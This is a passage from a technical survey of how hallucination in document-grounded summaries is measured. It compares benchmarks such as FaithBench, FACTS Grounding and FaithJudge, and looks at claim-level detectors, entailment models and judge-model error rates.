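Researchers test automatic detectors against human labels. For *FaithBench*, annotators compared summaries from 10 models with the source passages, marked each suspect span, linked it to the relevant part of the passage and chose a label. "Unwanted" covers contradictions and unsupported material, "benign" covers additions supported by world knowledge or common sense, and "questionable" covers cases on which people would disagree. Most of the annotators specialized in hallucination detection. The 2024 paper covers 66 passages, and the version that Tamber and colleagues analyze has 75 passages and 750 summaries.

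Tamber and colleagues gave each summary the most severe label that a majority of its annotators supported. Their counts yield three different rates for the same summaries.

| What counts as a hallucination | Summaries (of 750) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted only | 396 | 52.8% |
| Unwanted or questionable | 463 | 61.7% |
| Unwanted, questionable or benign | 547 | 72.9% |

The last row comes closest to the standard for a system that must add nothing to the source. One summary in five falls into the two disputed categories, so the rate changes by 20 percentage points depending on whether they are counted.

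Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, identify differences in readers' background knowledge as one of two common causes of disagreement about whether a source supports a claim. In one example, a news story mentions that Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963, and a summary says he won the Masters Tournament. Golf fans know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, so they read the summary as a paraphrase, while other readers see an unsupported claim.

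A summary's wording can also be ambiguous. One summary of a story about a factory says the factory moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source dates the protests to 2007 but not the move, so the sentence is accurate if "in 2007" refers to the protests and unsupported if it refers to the move. Another summary of the same story calls a July 2013 explosion the factory's last one, which the source doesn't establish. Two of the three *FaithBench* annotators labeled the sentence about the explosion questionable.

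*FaithBench* uses passages whose summaries had often caused detectors to disagree, so its rates don't describe ordinary output. Selecting for disagreement also tends to push detector accuracy toward 50%. If two detectors are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, they disagree on 18% of summaries. Exactly one is right in each of those cases, so their accuracy on them averages 50%, regardless of how accurate they are on other summaries.

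*FaithBench* selected whole passages, not single summaries, so the effect is weaker than in this example, but the published results are consistent with it. Tamber and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on supported and on unsupported outputs, which is 50% for random guessing. When judging whole summaries, the open version of Vectara's detector, which *FaithBench* had used to select passages, scored 76.6% on an older collection, AggreFact, and 52.6% on *FaithBench*. GPT-4o, also used in the selection, scored 85.1% on a collection called RAGTruth and 62.5% on *FaithBench*. The best result on *FaithBench*, 68.8%, came from o3-mini, which was not used in the selection. With the same prompt, o3-mini scored about 80% on AggreFact and RAGTruth, which suggests that the *FaithBench* summaries are also hard in themselves. But it scored only 69.2% on a fourth collection,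 TofuEval, so *FaithBench* is not uniquely hard for it.

Ding and colleagues propose replacing the vague middle labels with definitions that an annotator can check. Let *D* be the source, *E* reliable outside knowledge, and *s* the sentence. The symbol ⊨ means "entails", and ⊭ means "does not entail".

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | *D* ⊨ *s*, and *D* contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in *s* |
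| Implicitly supported | *D* ⊨ *s*, but some part of *s* has no direct equivalent in *D* |
| Contradicting | *D* ⊨ not *s* |
| Out-dependent | *D* ⊭ *s*, but *D* and *E* together ⊨ *s* |
| Fabricated | *D* doesn't contradict *s*, and *D* and *E* together ⊭ *s* |

Annotators give a separate label to sentences without factual content, such as offers of further help. If a sentence has several readings that would receive different labels, they mark it as ambiguous and record the label for each reading. An annotator who chooses "out-dependent" must cite a reliable web page so that a colleague can check the decision. The labels still depend on how thoroughly annotators search, because a true but obscure addition looks fabricated until somebody finds a page that supports it.

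Two annotators applied the scheme to 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. They judged 74% of the sentences supported, 15% contradicting or fabricated, 9% out-dependent and fewer than 1% ambiguous. Contradicting and fabricated sentences made up 3% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output, 6% of GPT-5's and 32% of Qwen3-8B's. But another 16% of GPT-5's sentences were out-dependent or ambiguous, a share that only DeepSeek-V3 matched. If the output may not rely on outside knowledge, GPT-5's rate could therefore be as high as 22%. The source documents came from *FaithBench*, so these figures also come from unusually difficult passages.

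### Vectara's leaderboard

Careful human labeling is too slow to cover every new model, so public leaderboards rely on detectors. Vectara gives each model the articles one at a time with the prompt described above. It then scores the summaries with its own detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM).

The articles are private, which makes it harder for developers to tune a model to them. They cover ten fields, including law, medicine, finance and sports. Vectara classifies 3,792 of them as low in complexity and 3,939 as high.

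When the new leaderboard opened in November 2025, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, a small, cheap Google model, had the lowest measured hallucination rate, 3.3%. Models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM were close behind. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%. Gemini 3 Pro, a much more capable model that Google had just released, had a measured rate of 13.6%, about four times that of Gemini-2.5-flash-lite.

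Reasoning may explain part of that gap, but detector errors may also contribute. Across the four collections that Tamber and colleagues used, the open version of HHEM averaged 65.8% balanced accuracy on whole summaries. Vectara scores the leaderboard with a commercial version, which may do better. If a detector flags loose paraphrases as hallucinations, it favors models that copy the source's wording over models that rephrase it. Vectara also sells the detector and a tool for correcting hallucinations, so independent checks of the scores would be useful.

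### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues, several of them from Vectara, developed FaithJudge to reduce detector error. It uses articles for which people have already labeled several summaries. The judge model receives the article, those summaries with their labels and marked passages, and the new summary to assess. The labeled summaries show which mistakes other models made on the same article.

In a test of the method on *FaithBench*, the judge assessed each summary with the other nine as examples. With o3-mini as the judge, the method achieved 84.0% balanced accuracy, compared with 68.8% for the best method without such examples. Combining several judges by majority vote did no better.

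The judge caught 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 clean ones (13%). It also flagged as hallucinated 34 of the 84 benign summaries (40%), whose additions were correct, and 38 of the 67 questionable ones (57%).

These error rates affect any measurement made with the judge. If the true rate is *r*, the judge catches a share *s* of hallucinated outputs and wrongly flags a share *f* of clean ones, the measured rate is

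*m* = *rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*.

If a detector flags 81% of hallucinated outputs (*s*) and 13% of faithful ones (*f*), a model that hallucinates in 5% of its outputs would have a measured rate of about 17%, and most of the flagged outputs would be false alarms.

The leaderboard that uses FaithJudge takes only some of its sources from *FaithBench*, and it also covers question answering and overviews written from structured data. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates for selected models, ranging from 6.26% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B. The judge must wrongly flag fewer than 13% of clean outputs on this leaderboard, because otherwise no model could have a measured rate as low as 6.26%. GPT-4o's rate was 15.85%. The rate for o3-mini-high was 12.52%, about 16 times its rate on Vectara's older leaderboard a few months earlier.

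FaithJudge needs human labels for every article, so it can rank new models on a fixed set of articles but can't check an answer written from a new article. Its examples also come from older models, and a newer model may make mistakes that the examples don't include.

### FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding tests longer answers to more varied requests. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced it, most of the requests were for fact-finding or summaries. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 examples, half of them private. Each consists of a document, a request written by a person and an instruction to answer only from the document. The documents average about 2,500 tokens and can be as long as 32,000. The researchers removed requests that called for creative writing, mathematics or expert knowledge.

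Judge models assess each response in two stages. In one, they check whether the response addresses the request. For example, a model asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter might reply only that the company faced challenges that affected revenue. This reply fails because it is useless, even though it is faithful to the document. In the other stage, the judges check whether the document supports every claim that needs support, and a single unsupported claim fails the whole response.

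The first version used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges and averaged their verdicts on whether the source supported the response. A response failed the usefulness stage only if all three judges rejected it, and this stage lowered scores by 1 to 5 points. Final scores in the original paper ranged from 61.7% for o1-preview to 83.6% for an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

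Jacovi and colleagues used several models as judges because models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. The judges also differed in strictness. On the public examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 69.2% of o1-preview's responses as supported, while GPT-4o accepted 50.1%.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 2 on December 9, 2025, as part of a wider set of factuality tests. The new version kept the prompts but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The next table gives selected scores from *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025). Most have a margin of error of about 2 points.

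| Model | Responses that passed, version 2 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

Scores fell sharply between the two versions. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.3% under version 1, about 14 and 15 points higher than the scores in the table. The documents and requests had not changed, so the judges are the likely cause.

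Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human raters on 320 responses, and the results support this explanation. The judges' precision and recall figures imply that the raters accepted 252 responses and rejected 68, and can be used to reconstruct each judge's errors.

| Judge | Version | Unsupported responses caught (of 68) | Supported responses wrongly rejected (of 252) | Share rejected overall |
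|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 10 | 3 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 20 | 29 | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 19 | 54 | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 33 | 42 | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 46 | 69 | 36% |

On average, the old judges rejected 14% of the responses and the new ones 30%, while the human raters rejected 21%. Version 1 therefore probably overstated how faithful models were, and version 2 may understate it. The new judges catch far more unsupported responses, but more than half of their rejections on this test set were wrong. They are more useful for comparing models over many responses than for deciding whether a particular response is faithful.

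### Rates in tools that people use

Leaderboards test models through a fixed prompt, while most people use products that select documents, add hidden instructions and format the answer. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested three such products on a task a reporter might face. They collected 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They wrote five questions, ranging from a broad request for the main arguments to a detailed question about particular court cases, and asked each question with 10, 100 and 300 of the documents supplied.

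The products were ChatGPT with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and NotebookLM, a Google tool that retrieves passages from uploaded documents and cites them. ChatGPT accepted at most 100 documents, so it produced 10 responses and the other two produced 15 each. One researcher checked all 40 responses sentence by sentence in the summer of 2025.

Twelve responses (30%) contained a hallucination: 4 of 10 from ChatGPT, 6 of 15 from Gemini and 2 of 15 from NotebookLM. (The paper's results section swaps the counts for ChatGPT and Gemini, but its methods section makes clear which tool produced 10 responses.)

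The researchers credit NotebookLM's citations for its lower rate. This is plausible, since a model that must cite a passage has less room to generalize, but the evidence is weak. With 15 responses per tool, the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 38% for NotebookLM and from about 20% to 64% for Gemini. The products also use different models and handle documents differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of citations.

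The errors came in clusters. Affected responses contained an average of 4 hallucinations for Gemini, 3 for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT, with 36 hallucinations in total. If these had been spread at random over the 40 responses, about 24 responses would have contained at least one, twice the actual number. The formula that converts a claim rate into an output rate assumes that errors are independent, so it can considerably overstate the share of affected outputs.

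Most of the hallucinations were what Hagar and colleagues call interpretive overconfidence, and few were invented names or numbers. The tools described articles as written for a general audience when nothing in the documents supported that. They also dropped attributions, which turned a senator's opinion about the dangers of TikTok into a statement of fact. In one of the more serious cases, ChatGPT presented the proposed ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea absent from the document it cited. A checker who only compares names, dates and figures with the source would miss most of these errors.

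### Why the rates differ so much

Four of these measurements include GPT-5 or a product that ran on it.

| Measurement | Date | Material | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 2025 | Summaries of *FaithBench* passages | Sentences that are contradicting or fabricated | 6% |
| Vectara | November 2025 | Summaries of about 7,700 articles | Summaries that HHEM scores below 0.5 | Above 10% |
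| FACTS Grounding, version 2 | December 2025 | Long answers from one document | Responses with an unsupported claim, or unhelpful | 30.4% |
| Hagar and colleagues | August 2025 | ChatGPT with 10 or 100 documents | Responses with a hallucination | 40% (4 of 10) |

Much of the spread in reported rates comes from whether the rate is per sentence or per output. The summaries that Ding and colleagues labeled average five sentences. If 6% of sentences are unfaithful and errors are independent, about 27% of five-sentence summaries contain at least one unfaithful sentence, which is close to the FACTS figure. The estimate would be lower if errors tend to occur together in the same summaries.

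Studies also define hallucination differently. Ding and colleagues treat a quotation from a clearly identified source as reliable, so a summary may state its content as fact. Hagar and colleagues count this as a hallucination. A summary that states the senator's opinion about TikTok as fact could therefore be counted as supported in the first study and as an error in the second.

Rankings carry over from one test to another somewhat better than failure rates do. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash rank high on both FaithJudge and FACTS Grounding, although Gemini 2.5 Pro fails 6.65% of the time on FaithJudge and 25.8% on FACTS Grounding. This evidence is weakened because Gemini 2.5 Flash is one of the FACTS judges and may score related models higher.

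For an operator, a rate from their own sources and prompt is worth more than any of these. A judge model can do most of the labeling if people also label a random sample of the outputs, including some that the judge passed. The sample gives estimates of *s*, the share of hallucinated outputs the judge catches, and *f*, the share of clean outputs it wrongly flags. Rearranging the earlier formula then gives the true rate:

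*r* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the test by Cheng and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an *s* of about 49% and an *f* of about 17%. With those values, a measured rate of 20% corresponds to a true rate of about 10%, and a measured rate of 25% corresponds to a true rate of about 26%. So a weak judge can make a large difference between two prompts look small, and a small error in estimating *f* can shift the corrected rate by several points.

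## Checking each claim against the source

A corrected hallucination rate describes a large set of outputs as a whole. To show an editor which sentence to remove from a particular summary, a detector has to compare the summary's individual claims with the source. Detectors usually split the output into claims, rewrite each claim to make sense on its own, find the relevant part of the source, score how well that part supports the claim, and combine the scores into a verdict.

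### The procedure on a one-line source

The Biden item in the GDELT Project transcript is a single sentence: "Joe Biden is traveling to China next week to discuss Ukraine." In its first run, Bison-32K repeated this and added a meeting with Xi Jinping, with trade and climate change on the agenda.

Someone has to decide how finely to split this output into separate facts. For example, "President Joe Biden" strictly contains the claim that Biden is president, and "ongoing conflict" contains the claim that fighting continues. The table below lists only the five main claims.

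Some claims need rewriting to make sense on their own, which researchers call decontextualization. For example, "the two leaders will also discuss trade" becomes "Joe Biden and Xi Jinping will discuss trade" so that a detector has the leaders' names. The meeting in this example is invented, and rewriting copies it into the claims about trade and climate change, so a single invention can count several times.

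The scores are illustrative and run from 0 (no support) to 1 (full support).

| Claim | Relevant source text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Biden will travel to China next week. | "traveling to China next week" | 0.98 |
| Biden will discuss Ukraine there. | "to discuss Ukraine" | 0.97 |
| Biden will meet Xi Jinping. | None | 0.10 |
| Biden and Xi will discuss trade. | None | 0.03 |
| Biden and Xi will discuss climate change. | None | 0.02 |

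The average score is 0.42, so a detector with a cutoff of 0.5 would reject the output. But if the model had stopped after the meeting with Xi, the average of the first three scores would be 0.68, and the output would pass with an invented meeting in it. A worst-claim rule, which scores the whole output by its lowest claim score, would give 0.10 and reject it.

Long sources are harder to check because many small detectors can read only 512 tokens at a time. *ORION Grounded in Context* (Gerner, Madvil and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the evaluation company Deepchecks that works around this limit. It drops greetings, titles and other text that makes no factual claim, cuts the source into chunks, and retrieves the chunks most relevant to each remaining claim. If retrieval misses the right chunk, a supported claim looks unsupported.

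Gerner and colleagues tested the system on RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which people marked the hallucinations. The system caught 87% of the responses that contained a hallucination, and 79% of its flags were correct. When the source was structured data instead of prose, only 64% of its flags were correct. The researchers attribute this partly to the difficulty of cutting formatted data into sensible chunks.

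### Averages and worst claims

If one claim in an output of *n* claims scores 0 and the rest score 1, the average is 1 − 1/*n*, or 0.95 for 20 claims. An output stays within its source only if the source supports every claim, so the worst-claim rule, which takes the lowest score instead of the average, matches the definition.

Averaging over claims is still common. *HalluScan*, a 2026 comparison of detectors, includes its own judge score, the fraction of an answer's claims that a judge model finds supported. This is a reasonable measure of how much of an answer is sound, but it can't show that the answer adds nothing to the source.

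People also seem to average across sentences when they judge whether a summary is faithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) studied four collections of summaries in which each summary has a single human label, faithful or unfaithful. They had five language models judge every sentence, then compared the human labels with the mean and the minimum of each model's judgments. The mean tracked the human labels more closely than the minimum did for all five models on two collections, and for three of the five on the other two.

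An unreliable judge could produce this pattern by itself, because one wrong flag changes the minimum completely but the mean only a little. The researchers therefore checked 492 sentences by hand and calculated that the judges were accurate enough to rule this out. They also reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had labeled faithful, and found that 61 were unfaithful. Developers often rank detectors by how well they agree with human labels like these, so a detector can rank higher by being as lenient as the annotators.

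The worst-claim rule rejects a whole output over a single false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of supported claims and its errors are independent, it will reject 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup> ≈ 23% of faithful outputs with 5 claims and 64% of those with 20. The rule therefore works better on short outputs, and long ones require a detector with very few false alarms. Showing the flagged claim beside the verdict lets readers dismiss a false alarm quickly.

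### Entailment models

Developers train entailment models on pairs of short texts to predict whether the first text entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. These models are small and fast, but early attempts to run them on whole documents and summaries did little better than guessing.

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, traced the failure to the length of the texts. In their example, the last sentence of a three-sentence summary has no support in the source. Given the whole source and the whole summary, an entailment model put the probability of entailment at 0.91. SummaC instead compares every source sentence with every summary sentence. If *E<sub>ij</sub>* is the probability that source sentence *i* entails summary sentence *j*, the support for sentence *j* is

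*s<sub>j</sub>* = max<sub>*i*</sub> *E<sub>ij</sub>*.

The three summary sentences scored 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the bad one is easy to identify from the separate scores. The simpler of SummaC's two versions averages them to 0.67, which makes the bad sentence hard to detect. An operator who uses SummaC can keep the separate scores and apply the worst-claim rule.

Comparing single sentences instead of whole texts raised one entailment model's balanced accuracy over six test collections from 56.4% to 70.3%. But a second model, trained on more varied data, scored 72.1% with both methods. Splitting the texts may therefore have made up for a weakness of particular models.

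AlignScore, a detector from 2023, was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven language tasks. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, scores each output sentence against every chunk, and averages the sentences' highest scores. Because a chunk holds several sentences, AlignScore can in principle combine evidence from neighboring sentences, which a method that compares against one source sentence at a time cannot do.

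Entailment models still tend to fail when they have to combine evidence. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives the example of an interview about airline delays. One speaker mentions that airlines blame weather and labor problems, which the airlines say are beyond their control. Another accepts the weather excuse but rejects the labor one. A summary reports that experts disagree with the airlines about both. Nearly every word of the summary fits the interview, and a detector has to combine the two speakers' statements to find that the part about weather is wrong.

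*How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), a test of detectors that run on ordinary computers, likewise warns that hallucinations can mislead entailment models by staying on the source's topic. For example, an invented meeting with Xi Jinping would fit the topic of a source about a presidential trip to China.

### Detectors trained on synthetic errors

Real errors with human labels are scarce, so *MiniCheck* uses GPT-4 to generate training examples. One method starts by breaking a claim into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only when read together. It then writes a document that includes all of these sentences, and a second version that leaves one out, so that the claim loses its support. The two documents share a topic and most of their content, so a detector can tell which one supports the claim only by checking each fact.

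The researchers added about 14,000 such examples to 21,000 existing entailment pairs. They tested the resulting detectors on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark they assembled from ten datasets in which people had checked sentences, mostly written by language models, against documents. The largest *MiniCheck* detector in that test, with 770 million parameters, reached 74.7% balanced accuracy, close to GPT-4's 75.3%. AlignScore reached 70.4% and the simpler version of SummaC 67.9%. Checking the benchmark's 13,000 claims cost 24 cents in computing time with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

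*FactCG* (2025) extends this approach by using graphs of related facts to build claims that take several steps to verify. Removing this material from one version's training data lowered its average score by 1.85 points and its score on summaries of CNN articles by 8.06. Its score rose slightly on a few of the other collections.

A detector of this kind learns the errors that its designers thought to create, and its accuracy can drop on a different kind of text. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a system for research groups that keep their data on their own machines. Before relying on MiniCheck, the developers tested it on 120 labeled responses from RAGTruth. They measured the probability that it scores a randomly chosen faithful response above a randomly chosen hallucinated one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The probability was 0.95 for question answering, the task they needed, but only 0.71 and 0.72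 for the other two tasks in RAGTruth, which include summarization. The sample is small, but the gap is large enough to give a team that plans to check summaries reason to look for another detector.

### Errors in the test labels

Every score above depends on human labels, and some of those labels are wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 collections, including all 11 then in LLM-AggreFact. They asked four language models for verdicts and set aside for human review the 344 cases in which a model disagreed with the human label and three judge models found that model's reasoning sound. The reviewers found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all the examples) and another 159 examples (9.1%) that were ambiguous.

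About half of the ambiguous examples involved background knowledge or unclear wording, which Ding and colleagues also describe as causes of disagreement. Most of the rest involved rounded numbers or something the document left implicit. Among the sampled summaries of CNN articles, the number of claims labeled unsupported fell from 47 to 21 after the cleanup. Before then, detectors had lost points for correctly accepting claims that were mislabeled as unsupported.

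The cleanup changed the ranking of detectors. Seo and colleagues use macro-F1, which builds on two quantities. Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for supported claims and the F1 for unsupported ones. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck scored 73.4 on the original labels, second among nine detectors, and 81.2 on the cleaned labels, where it ranked fifth. OpenAI's o1 scored 72.7 on the original labels and 85.4 on the cleaned ones.

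These corrections may favor language models. Reviewers looked only at cases where a model disagreed with the label, so they missed wrong labels that all four models agreed with. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but other models may make similar mistakes. The researchers also caution that the combined 16% doesn't describe the full collections, because they filtered and resampled the examples before the review. An earlier study, *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023), estimated that at least 6% of the labels in one of the collections were wrong.

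### Judge models

A judge model needs no special training to compare a claim with a source, and it does better than a small detector when the comparison takes several steps. On CoverBench, a collection of complex claims about tables and other difficult material, o1 scored 75.1 and the small detector MiniCheck scored 59.3. In that test, Seo and colleagues included nine worked examples in o1's prompt. Such examples improved the results of nearly every model they tried, probably because the examples show how to judge borderline cases that a short instruction doesn't cover.

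*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) shows how much two judges with the same accuracy can differ. It compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with five decision models, which return a fixed verdict and a probability instead of writing text. Each model judged 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, 943 of which contained a hallucination. The table shows the three most accurate judges.

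| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Hallucinated responses missed | Clean responses flagged | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% | $0.09 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% | $10.97 |
| Jev | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% | $0.22 |

Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers contain a hallucination. At these rates, Perplexity Decider would catch 34 of the 50 and raise 30 false alarms, while GPT-6 Sol would catch 47 and raise 274. A reviewer who checks every flag by hand might accept 274 false alarms in a legal brief but not in a stream of news summaries.

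GPT-6 Sol may be better than the table suggests. The researchers told it to give a verdict without an explanation, which probably isn't the best way to use a general model. Some of its false alarms could also be real hallucinations that RAGTruth's annotators missed. The judges' reported probabilities are a poor guide to which verdicts to trust, because the decision models were overconfident and the GPT-6 models were more so.

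### FaithLens, a detector that explains its verdict

MiniCheck and AlignScore return a score without an explanation, so a reader who wants to know what is wrong with a flagged sentence has to search the source. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, to write an explanation and then a verdict.

They started from the 52,000 public examples behind FactCG. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for the examples used in the first stage of training. Si and colleagues then applied three filters:

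- They discarded an example if DeepSeek's verdict disagreed with the known label, since its explanation would then defend a mistake.
- They kept an explanation only if reading it made Llama-3.1-8B more confident of the correct label.
- They grouped the examples by topic and took a central one from each group. A candidate stayed only if showing it to Llama made the model more confident of the right answer on at least half of these. This keeps easy examples of one type from crowding out the rest.

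The FaithLens model first learned to imitate the surviving examples. In a second stage, it wrote several answers to each new case, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. An answer earned one point for the correct verdict, one for the correct format, and one if its explanation led an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B to the correct verdict.

The point for the explanation measures quality only indirectly. An explanation that helps a weaker model probably contains the relevant evidence, but a bare statement that the claim is unsupported might also work. The reward did raise GPT-4.1's average rating of the explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness, from 84.7 to 90.4 out of 100. However, GPT-4.1 rated only explanations of correct verdicts, so the ratings don't show how convincing FaithLens's explanations are when its verdict is wrong.

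Si and colleagues tested the detectors on 12 collections from the benchmark that Seo and colleagues had cleaned. Costs are for about 1,200 claims.

| Detector | Macro-F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 80.7 | Not reported |
| FactCG | 78.2 | Not reported |
| AlignScore | 75.6 | Not reported |

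FaithLens and GPT-5.2 are effectively tied. With 1,200 claims, the margin of error is about 2 points, and GPT-5.2 did better on seven of the collections and FaithLens on four. The difference in cost is about 150-fold, which matters much more. FaithLens also beat DeepSeek, the model that wrote its explanations.

The filters account for a good part of this. Without them, the score fell to 81.2, even though the model had nearly twice as many training examples. Without the second stage of training, it fell to 82.6. The cleaned benchmark leaves out ambiguous claims. Ordinary output contains many of them, so all of these detectors would probably do worse on it.

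Splitting sentences into smaller claims barely changed the detectors' scores. FaithLens went from 86.4 to 86.6 and GPT-5.2 from 86.1 to 85.9. Rewriting sentences to stand alone changed neither score by more than 0.1. *MiniCheck* had reported similar results for GPT-4, at two to four times the cost. In both tests the detectors already received single sentences, so the results don't show that a detector can judge a whole page at once.

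Splitting a summary into claims may reduce accuracy when the source is long. In *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025) used book chapters averaging about 5,100 tokens and altered or added one sentence in roughly half of the summaries. GPT-4o-mini reached 57.4% balanced accuracy when it judged each summary in one step and 54.0% when it first extracted the claims and then checked them one by one, neither much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

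A sentence is usually a small enough unit for accurate checking. Splitting it further is more useful for showing a reader which part lacks support. Two sentences of Bison-32K's summary contain all the additions about Xi, trade and climate change, and an editor may want to see each addition separately.

### The FINAL benchmark

Finding the exact error in a summary is harder than noticing that something is wrong. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) introduces FINAL, a benchmark that measures how well detectors do this. A detector has to describe every error in plain words, such as "the summary says both astronauts were 39, but the text gives 38 for one of them," because highlighting a word or marking a claim as false would often leave it unclear which part was wrong.

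The researchers began with 1,650 summaries from an existing collection. Earlier annotators had labeled 500 consistent with the source and 1,150 inconsistent, with a short explanation for each inconsistent one. The researchers rewrote the explanations so that each described a single error. Only a quarter were usable as they stood.

They then asked a language model to suggest errors that the earlier annotators had missed, and decided themselves which suggestions were right. This raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131. Of the 500 supposedly clean summaries, 128 contained at least one error. After removing cases they couldn't settle, they had 1,405 summaries, 284 of them clean. Two people reviewed 150 examples and agreed 88% of the time.

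The 128 errors can distort evaluations of detectors. If about a quarter of the "clean" examples contain errors, a detector that finds them all will appear to have a false alarm rate of at least 26%, while one that misses them will look more precise.

Of the four models from 2024 tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. It found 67% of the errors, and 66% of the errors it reported were real, for an F1 of 0.67. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama-3.1-405B scored 0.59 or lower. Current models may well do better, but the study's two lessons about prompting are easy to try on them.

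Letting the models reason freely before listing errors gave an average F1 of 0.60. Making them split the summary into facts and check each one gave 0.55, because they found fewer of the errors (48% on average, against 57%). Asking for a list of errors also worked better than asking whether there were any. When the models had to answer only yes or no, they missed many summaries that they would have flagged when listing errors.

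### Omissions and true additions

Peisakhovsky and colleagues sorted the models' mistakes by hand. In many false alarms, the models flagged a summary for leaving something out, although the prompt limited the check to what the summary contained. In others, the models failed to draw an obvious inference from the source.

For all four models, the most common kind of missed error was a true statement that the source doesn't contain. For example, a source describes a Japanese spacecraft landing on an asteroid without naming the asteroid, and the summary calls it Ryugu. The name is correct, so a model that learned it in training may accept the summary.

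To test this explanation, the researchers took true additions that the judge had missed and replaced them with false ones of the same kind, such as another British city in place of London. The source supported neither version, but the judge now caught 88.1% of the errors. Some of that improvement could be chance, because the test used only errors the judge had already missed once. Still, such a large increase is strong evidence that the judge was partly checking the claim against its own knowledge. *HalluScan* has this weakness by design, because it tells its judge to consider general knowledge as well as the source.

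This failure matters most when the source is a single line. Such a source has almost nothing to omit, so false alarms about omissions should be rare. Most errors will be additions, and the models that write and check them draw on the same public knowledge. In the Trump item, Bison-32K added Mar-a-Lago because the announcement took place there, and a judge trained on text about the announcement is likely to accept the addition for the same reason. A longer article would probably have named the estate, leaving less for either model to fill in.

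Before trusting a judge, an operator can run the researchers' test on it by replacing Mar-a-Lago in the summary with a hotel in Chicago, leaving the transcript unchanged, and asking for a new verdict. If the judge accepts Mar-a-Lago but rejects the hotel, it isn't judging by the source. It may also help to require the judge to quote the words in the source that support each claim. Software can then confirm that the quotation exists, and the transcript has no sentence the judge could quote to support Mar-a-Lago.

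A much cruder check is also worth running on short sources. It flags any person, place or organization in a summary that the source doesn't mention. Laban and colleagues tested a program that does this, and it was the weakest method across their six collections, at 56.8% balanced accuracy. But on the one-sentence BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues labeled, where most of the errors are additions, it scored 63.3%, second only to the better version of SummaC at 66.4%. The program doesn't use outside knowledge, so it would flag Xi Jinping and Mar-a-Lago whether or not those details were true, but it would miss trade and climate change because they aren't names.

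## Detecting unsupported text from signals inside the model

A judge model can mistake a true detail that is missing from the source, such as "Mar-a-Lago", for supported content, and the finished text doesn't show where the detail came from. Some detectors instead estimate how much the writing model drew on the source, using the intermediate values it computed while choosing each token.

### Attention, token probabilities and hidden states

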